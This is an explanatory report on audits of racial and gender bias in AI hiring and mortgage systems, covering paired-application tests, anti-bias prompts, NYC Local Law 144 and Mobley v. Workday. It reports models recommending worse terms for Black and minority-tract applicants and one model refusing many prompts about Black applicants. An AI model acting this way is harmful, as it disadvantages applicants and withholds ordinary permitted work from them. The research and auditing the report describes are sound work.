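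The disagreement between studies also limits what an auditor can conclude from any published test. A vendor might cite *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which found no significant gaps, and a critic might cite the 85.1% figure for embedding models, but neither study tested the vendor's product. An auditor should test the employer's own model version, prompt, format and cutoff, using realistic résumés of varying quality.

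A matched test still misses proxies for race and gender in the rest of the application. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, the selection-rate ratios barely changed, and models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from the remaining text. The ratios might reflect differences in qualifications, proxies or both.

### How people respond to a biased recommendation

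Most employers have a person make the final decision, so the effect of a model's bias depends on whether that person corrects it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 jobs. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured a racial group. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

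Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to a summary of the study in *BiasLab* (2026). Since the participants had shown no preference before, the recommendations must have caused the difference.

The 90% is a maximum, and a simulated AI that strongly favours one race is much more biased than a model with a gap of two or three percentage points. If a reviewer who would otherwise choose evenly between two candidates picks the recommended one 90% of the time, the reviewer is in effect following the AI in 80% of cases and choosing independently in the rest. At that rate, a gap of 2.12 points in the recommendations would shrink only to about 1.7 points in the final decisions. A small bias might also be harder to notice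 than a large one, because no single recommendation looks suspicious. An auditor who tests only the model therefore needs separate evidence, such as how often reviewers overrule the model for applicants from each group, before counting human review as a safeguard.

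## Paired-application tests of mortgage models

Most tests of hiring models use invented résumés, because employers rarely release real ones. Researchers who test mortgage models can start from real applications, since the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires American lenders to report them, and lenders reported about 10 million for 2023. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the HMDA data as the only standardised national source that gives the public both applicants' finances and lenders' reasons for denial.

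### What the mortgage records contain

A record includes the applicant's income and race, the loan amount and the census tract, a small statistical area. It also includes two standard measures of risk, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the home's price). The record lists the interest rate for approved loans and one or more of nine standard reasons for denials, such as "collateral" or "other".

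The main omission from the public HMDA data is the credit score. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, withholds it and the property's address to protect privacy. NAFCU, a credit union association, lists other omissions, including the application date and the result from any automated underwriting system. The CFPB also publishes some values, such as age and loan amount, only as ranges, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues Final Guidance on HMDA Data* (2018).

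Public mortgage records omit credit scores, so a gap in their denial rates can't establish discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential data and found that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. A paired test removes differences in financial risk by giving both versions of an application the same finances. The public records supply realistic combinations of income, debt and loan size, but researchers have to invent a credit score or leave it out.

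### Changing the applicant's stated race

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues drew 1,000 applications from the 2022 records and made six versions of each, combining two races with invented credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. The prompt included the loan terms, the applicant's finances and state, and a line such as "Race: Black". GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, then approved or denied the loan and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

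The August 2025 version of the paper estimates the effect of race with a regression:

outcome = b₁ × credit score + b₂ × Black + loan effect

"Black" is 1 for versions labelled Black and 0 for versions labelled white. The loan effect is a separate constant for each original application, so b₂ is estimated only from differences between versions of the same application. The credit score is measured in standard deviations, each equal to 61 points.

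Black applicants' approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower than white applicants', and their interest rate was 0.35 percentage points (35 basis points) higher. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants. The ratio of these two rates is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the model denied Black applicants about three times as often as white applicants.

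Dividing b₂ by b₁ converts the gaps into credit-score points. A difference of one standard deviation in the score (61 points) changed the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points and the interest rate by 69 basis points. The approval gap of 8.5 percentage points is equivalent to about 120 credit-score points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61), and the interest-rate gap to about 30. The approval figure is so high partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved most applicants whatever their score, which makes the denominator small. The interest-rate figure is a better guide to how much race mattered.

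The gaps were larger for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score one standard deviation below average, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest-rate gap 47 basis points. On a loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $99 more a month, or $35,700 over 30 years. The approval gap was about 15 points for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was one standard deviation above average.

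In a further experiment, Bowen and colleagues compared each label with a prompt that did not mention race. The label "Black" lowered the approval rate by 7.7 points, while "white" raised it by only 0.8, so most of the gap was a penalty for Black applicants. "Hispanic" lowered it by 1.2 points. Stating the applicant's sex made no significant difference.

### Results for eight models

The researchers repeated the main experiment with seven other models, which were among the most advanced available in April 2024.

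| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval gap (points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | −0.3 (not significant) | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 1.1 | 19 |
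| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.3 (not significant) | 24 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the three without a significant approval gap. A model that approves nearly everyone can show only a small gap in approvals, so an auditor should also compare interest rates.

More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Claude 3 Opus had a much larger approval gap than the smaller Sonnet, but it answered only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about white applicants, so its estimate leaves out many Black applicants. In a lender's system, those refusals might cause delays that an approval rate would not show.

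When the researchers repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment three months later, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the interest gap from 35 to 44 basis points. The change in approvals is more than six times its standard error, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. OpenAI may have altered the model or the system that runs it. Because results can change over time, a lender that relies on a hosted model needs to repeat its tests.

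### Names and cities instead of a stated race

A lender is unlikely to put an applicant's race into a prompt, but the prompt may well contain a name or an address. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the race line with a name that most Americans associate with Black or white people. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and its interest gap to 10 basis points, both still significant. In another version, they named the city with either the highest or the lowest share of Black residents in the state. This produced an interest gap of 6 basis points and no significant gap in approvals.

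Names affected only some models' decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann found no approval gap between Black and white names in Gemma 3, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in the credit decisions of five newer models. The large gaps found when prompts stated an applicant's race are therefore a poor estimate of the gaps applicants would face if a lender's prompt included their names but not their race.

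A model might also infer race from the finances alone. To check this, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to records with actual credit scores and left race out of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average, but only 5.5 basis points higher after adjustment for credit score and the two risk ratios. The adjusted difference is not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a gap of up to about 15 basis points.

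### Telling the model to use no bias

The researchers then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. They also tried an instruction to comply with fair lending law. Both tests used GPT-4 Turbo with the race line in the prompt. The last two columns show how each instruction changed the recommended rates.

| Instruction | Approval gap (points) | Interest gap (basis points) | Change for white applicants | Change for Black applicants |
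|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 35 | – | – |
| Use no bias | 0 | 14 | −11 | −32 |
| Comply with the law | 2.4 | 25 | +18 | +8 |

The plain instruction eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap by about 60%. The legal instruction raised rates for both groups compared with no instruction, and it narrowed the rate gap only because rates rose more for white applicants than for Black ones. An auditor who reported only the gap would count this as an improvement, even though Black applicants received higher rates.

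### Changing only the neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues left out the applicant's race and changed the neighbourhood. They selected home purchase applications that lenders had denied in 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. All came from tracts where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each application, they found a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area whose relative income was within 10% of the original tract's.

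This produced 8,373 pairs, each containing the same application once with the original tract's data and once with the white tract's. The two prompts differed only in the lines giving the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its minority population percentage. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters assessed every pair with no special instruction and with each of three anti-bias instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

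Without an instruction, three of the four models denied the minority-tract versions significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B in New York, which denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic tracts but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white tracts. The ratio of the two approval rates is about 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule.

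The first anti-bias instruction required decisions to be fair and to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against credit discrimination. The second told the model to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood's make-up. The third gave the model the role of a fair lending examiner and warned that proxy discrimination is illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

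| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap in all four models. Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood worked best, cutting the gap in Llama-3.1-8B by more than half, while the examiner role widened the gap in three models. The smallest changes mean little, because the averages give the 44 pairs from Black tracts in California the same weight as the 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. Three or four changed decisions among those 44 pairs could alone produce Qwen's increase from 4.1 to 4.6.

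### Different reasons for the same denial

A model can also treat applicants unequally in the reasons it gives for a denial. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons only in pairs where the model had denied both versions, so both sets of denials covered the same applicants. The model usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-tract version. The table gives some of the paper's more striking examples, with the share of denials in which the model cited each reason.

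| Model and tracts | Reason | Minority tract | White tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, Illinois | Credit history | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Black, Illinois | Incomplete application | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | Other | 51.3% | 7.7% |

In the New York example, Mistral denied 20.9% of applications in both versions, but it gave "other" as a reason in about 40 of 78 denials for Hispanic tracts and 6 of 78 for white ones. An audit of decisions alone would have missed this difference. The credit history figures are also odd, because the prompt contained no information about credit history.

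The reasons for a denial matter because the applicant may try again. Someone told that their debts are too high can pay some of them off, but someone told only "other" doesn't know what to change or dispute. The federal rule on credit discrimination requires lenders to give specific reasons, so a lender that passed on an unexplained "other" might violate it.

To check the models' reasons against those of the actual lender, the researchers used the Jaccard similarity:

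J = number of reasons on both lists / number of different reasons on either list

If the lender cited debt and credit history, and the model cited debt, collateral and cash, one reason is on both lists and four are on at least one, so J is 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. A poor match was likely, since the models lacked information that the lenders had. Three models matched the lender slightly less well in the minority-tract version, the one the lender actually saw. This suggests the models' extra reasons did not come from the applicant's file.

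Anti-bias instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. With no instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number rose to 35 with the instruction to obey the law and to 29 with the examiner role. According to the paper's abstract, anti-bias prompting increases this disparity, but the number fell to 15 when the instruction was to ignore the neighbourhood. With that instruction, however, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of 15 combinations, although it had shown no such difference before.

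### How far the results apply to real lending

Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy and point out that race never appears in the prompt. The prompt does omit the applicant's race, but it gives the tract's minority percentage, which comes much closer to naming race than an address does. A lender has no obvious reason to include that figure. The experiment shows how models react when told the racial make-up of an area, but not whether they would infer it from an address.

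The choice of applications probably widened the gaps, because lenders had denied all of them and the GPT-4 Turbo results suggest that gaps are widest for weak applications. Every original also came from a minority tract, so only the white versions combined an applicant from one area with data from another. Moving denied applications from white tracts to minority tracts would show whether this mismatch affects the results, and including approved loans would show how the models treat stronger applicants.

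The researchers acknowledge that the missing credit score may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) provide some evidence that adding financial information to a sparse prompt reduces bias in some models but not in others. They stated the applicant's race and gave the model either a credit score alone or a fuller financial profile. With the fuller profile, the interest-rate gap fell from 59 to 5 basis points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 20 to 14 in Mistral, two models that Agarwal and colleagues also tested. But in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 13 to 32.

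Model size is another limit. Lenders are more likely to use larger or proprietary models than ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and small models may follow instructions less reliably.

Lenders also have more use for language models in checking documents than in deciding on loans, and names can affect those checks. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on identifying which deposits on a bank statement could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. They flagged 52.9% when Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names were written in Latin letters. The question lends itself to guessing from the name, and the test concerns national origin more than race. Still, a loan officer who acted on these flags would ask some applicants for more paperwork than others.

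### Why the anti-bias instruction worked in only one study

The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Of the possible causes, only wording has some experimental support. With GPT-4 Turbo, a plain request to avoid bias worked better than a reference to the law. In the neighbourhood study, two of the three instructions cited the law, and the third was the most effective on average. Citing discrimination law may make a model more cautious without specifying which information to ignore.

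The other explanations are conjecture:

- GPT-4 Turbo may simply be better at following instructions than the small models.
- A race line is easy to identify as irrelevant, whereas a tract's income and population may look like legitimate information about the property.
- Bowen and colleagues put their instruction directly before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, and used a chat format that was not native to the models. This may have weakened the instructions.

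Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both kinds of model the same applications and independently varying the racial signal, the instruction's wording and its position. Nobody has shown that the instruction "use no bias" works when a name or a city is the only racial signal GPT-4 Turbo receives, which is the more realistic case for a lender.

Cook and Kazinnik worry that such instructions mask bias without removing it. They base this on how strongly the models represent race internally, not on a trial of the instructions. Edits to a prompt can also create a racial gap. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model rewrite prompts until Gemma 3 disadvantaged Black names, without asking for a biased outcome. A lender that relies on an instruction should therefore repeat the paired test after every change to the prompt or the model.

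### Whether the gaps come from training text

Neither study examined a training corpus. Bowen and colleagues suggest that training data and modelling choices embed racial bias, and Agarwal and colleagues refer to proxies embedded in the models' weights. Training text is a plausible source of the bias, since a web corpus contains both prejudice and factual reporting on unequal lending, but this is an inference.

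One comparison in the neighbourhood study suggests that later training, and not only the original corpus, affects which disparities appear. Llama-Open-Finance-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on financial material, so both models learned from the same original corpus. The finance model had a smaller average gap in denials, but it cited insufficient cash more often for minority tracts in 8 of 15 combinations, while the original model did so in none.

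A direct test would need a model with an open corpus, such as OLMo. Researchers would find the documents that link Black people or minority neighbourhoods with default, denied credit or low property values. They would then repeat part of the pretraining twice, once without those documents and once without an equal number of random documents on similar subjects. Each version would need several random seeds. The versions would also need identical post-training, because a base model may approve every application regardless of risk.

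All the versions would then assess the same mortgage pairs, and the test would measure both approvals and interest rates. If the gap shrank only after the targeted removal, those documents would be a cause. If it stayed the same, the association might come from text that the search had missed, or from post-training. Testing each version before and after post-training would help distinguish these two explanations. The prompts would include worked examples so that the base models gave usable answers.

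## Records and lawsuits from hiring systems in use

Paired-application tests use invented or altered applications, while hiring systems in use produce records of real applicants. Journalists, regulators and plaintiffs have made some of these records public. The records can cover millions of decisions, but the employer or vendor usually controls them.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known case comes from a Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which reported that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to review résumés and rate candidates from one to five stars. Dastin's sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project.

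Amazon's recruiting models learned from patterns in résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the team had noticed that the system did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. According to passages of the Reuters story in Superpunch's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), the system penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

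Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but this did not rule out discrimination in other ways. The company had abandoned the tool by early 2017, and Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this risk as the reason. Bias may not have been the only problem, since Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) also reports that the technology was returning results almost at random.

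If the story is right, the bias came from task data (the company's own past applications), and a general training corpus need not have contributed. A shortage of women in such data does not by itself make a model penalise them. If a model learns to predict whom a company hired, and recruiters hired equally qualified men and women at the same rate, the word "women's" does not improve its predictions. A penalty can arise if recruiters hired women less often than equally qualified men, or if the model rates résumés by their resemblance to past ones.

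The case is good evidence that deleting a few obvious words does not remove proxies for gender. But the tool was a trial project, and the case rests on insiders' accounts instead of published test results, so it is little help in estimating how much harm such a tool does.

### What New York City's Local Law 144 measures

New York City requires some employers to publish figures on their screening tools. The law and its rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), cover software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify, rank or recommend candidates for jobs or promotions. They apply only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several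 equal factors.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

For tools that select or classify candidates, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

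scoring rate = share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants

The median can be far from the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio of scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.33.

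Results for small groups are also unstable. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result that fails the four-fifths rule and still comply, although other discrimination laws still apply. The required calculations do not cover the training corpus, the task data or whether scores predict job performance. Candidates can request the type and source of the data collected for the tool, but the employer does not have to explain how the tool learned from that data.

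### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Most employers have not published an audit of their hiring systems. Galdón-Clavell (2026) reports in *Applied and Filtered* that Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found that only 5% had posted one. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

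These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is violating the law, uses no covered tool, or has decided that its tool does not influence hiring decisions enough to be covered. The published results are also a biased sample, because an employer with a bad result has a strong incentive to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law does not apply. Of the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96% reported ratios above 0.8.

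In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

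The agency replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, to study why so few people complained, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Enforcement that depends on complaints is unlikely to work well here, because rejected applicants rarely know how a tool treated anyone else.

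The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. It is not yet clear how much of this effort will go to Local Law 144.

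### How a pooled ratio hides gaps between jobs

Even a complete and honest audit can miss discrimination if it combines different jobs. Sarah Bana, an economist who studied one vendor's records, gives the example of a model that selects too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs (Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Invented numbers show the effect:

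| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio is 1. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no single job. If warehouses select 60% of every group and banks select 20%, a group that applies mostly to banks will have a lower pooled selection rate than a group that applies mostly to warehouses. The worked example in New York's rules pools records from several employers without separating their jobs.

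*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a pooled ratio of 0.90.

They then tested each position separately. A position counted as having an adverse impact if a group's selection-rate ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

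z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. The difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. For the finance job above, z is 2.83. With the same rates but only 30 applicants in each group, z would be 1.55, so testing each job separately can miss large gaps in jobs with few applicants.

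Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, compared with 0.5% for white applicants. Without the correction for testing many positions, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling positions by occupation still obscured many of these disparities. In computing and mathematics, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold for adverse impact, even though 16.7% of positions had an adverse impact on them.

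About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so many positions had too little data to test. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total impact as a result. The applicants who stated their race may also differ from the rest, which could bias the ratios in either direction.

The pymetrics models scored applicants on online games, not résumés. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Web text therefore cannot explain the gaps. They could come from the choice of employees, differences in how groups play the games, or both. The gaps remained even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. An auditor who finds a low ratio in a text-based system therefore should not assume that the text caused it.

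Records from one vendor can also show that the same applicants are rejected repeatedly, a harm that no single employer would see. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against several applications. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the résumés that Kline and colleagues sent to large employers. Without an independent measure of ability, however, they could not tell how many of the repeatedly rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

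### Which stage caused the gap

Records of outcomes rarely show where in the process a gap arose. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's request into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

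| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The paper argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts match candidates with vacancies. But the data don't include qualifications or work experience, and a difference in either could produce the same pattern. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did so, what search terms they used, which profiles the platform left out or the reasons for each shortlist. The agency did not know how the platform ranked candidates. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot separate the effects of the applicant pool, the software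 and the analysts.

The gap also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which limits how large the gap in percentage points can be. An auditor should therefore compare ratios as well as differences, and repeat the measurement.

Inspectors with access to a tool can find faults that outcome records do not identify. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported on such inspections in November 2024. Some recruitment tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred gender and ethnicity from names. These inferences are sometimes wrong, which weakens any bias audit that relies on them because some applicants will be put in the wrong group.

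### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a vendor to disclose records that it would not share voluntarily. In one closely watched case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker named Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large provider of human resources software, in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that run on Workday and was rejected every time, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

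Workday provides software to employers and does not hire the candidates itself, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law could apply to it. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

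In 2025 the court conditionally certified a collective action under the federal age discrimination law. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, the proposed group consists of applicants over 40 whom employers have rejected through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. The plaintiffs could then notify these people and invite them to join. The certification was not final, did not cover the race and disability claims, and did not establish that anyone had suffered discrimination.

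Three more plaintiffs later joined the case, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Workday asked the court to dismiss parts of the new complaint. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a judge deciding such a motion assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks whether the plaintiff would then have a legal claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion therefore still has to prove the allegations.

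Judge Rita Lin ruled on the latest version on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out the main points:

- The California claims can proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state.
- One plaintiff can argue that the tools use proxies for disability, such as signs of medical leave.
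- Another plaintiff cannot add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the court had not given permission for it.
- The plaintiffs cannot argue that Workday is liable for using the same procedures to hire its own staff, for the same reason.

On 6 July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026)).

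The statements about proxies are allegations, and the court made no finding in these rulings on whether Workday's tools discriminate, which data they learned from, or how their recommendations differ between groups. To trace a gap between groups to training data, the plaintiffs would need selection rates for each job, the inputs and scores of individual applicants, and a description of how Workday built its models. The parties may exchange such evidence before trial, but companies often ask courts to keep technical details confidential.

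The case could still give vendors more reason to test their models for each client and job. Bana told Dunham that legal exposure lies with the hiring firm, not the vendor, but the June ruling means Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening.

Employers have faced similar claims. In 2025 Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM, alleging that its screening software relied on proxies for race. Federal regulators have been less active. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) filed a brief supporting Mobley, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), it had brought no suit of its own over an employer's use of AI, even before a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the commission, calls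 existing civil rights law one of the few tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. Disparate impact matters especially for this kind of evidence because a plaintiff can begin with unequal outcomes, before anyone knows which stage of the system produced them.

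## Outcomes of lending systems in use

Lenders' records are better than employers' records for finding the cause of a gap in outcomes, because they include the applicant's finances and often show whether the borrower repaid. Most lending models use numbers, not text, so these gaps provide little evidence about training corpora. They do show which other causes an auditor has to rule out before attributing a gap to a corpus.

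### What explains the racial gap in mortgage denials

In 2018 and 2019, American mortgage lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues examined nearly 9 million of these applications, using confidential records that include credit scores. Each application had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems from government-backed mortgage institutions. These systems predict default from factors such as credit history, debts and cash reserves, and they may not use race or neighbourhood. Lenders do not have to follow the systems' recommendations.

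If lenders had followed every recommendation, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. A race-blind system can produce a gap this large because its inputs differ between groups. For example, Black applicants' average credit score was about 40 points lower than white applicants'. The researchers then measured how much of the gap in lenders' own decisions remained after adjusting for risk.

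| Adjustment | Black–white gap in denials (points) | Hispanic–white gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt ratios, income, lender and other factors | 2 | 1 |

A similar study of lending in the early 1990s found a remaining gap of about 8 points.

Part of the remaining 2-point gap probably reflects risks missing from the records. After the same adjustments, the automated systems still recommended approval 1.5 points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. Since the systems cannot use race, this difference must come from factors the researchers could not see. The difference was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation is weaker for them.

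Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps (correlations of 0.5 to 0.65), and the most lenient had gaps near zero. The researchers infer that strict lenders add requirements that minority applicants meet less often. This is plausible, but a lender that rejects more people has more opportunities to treat applicants differently by race, so the correlation does not rule out bias.

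Prejudiced loan officers are unlikely to be the main cause of the unexplained gaps, because online lenders that automate more of the process had gaps at least as large as other lenders'. Paperwork may matter more, since lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or unverified information. Surveys also suggest that minority borrowers received poorer service, so some applicants may have been denied because nobody helped them find a missing document.

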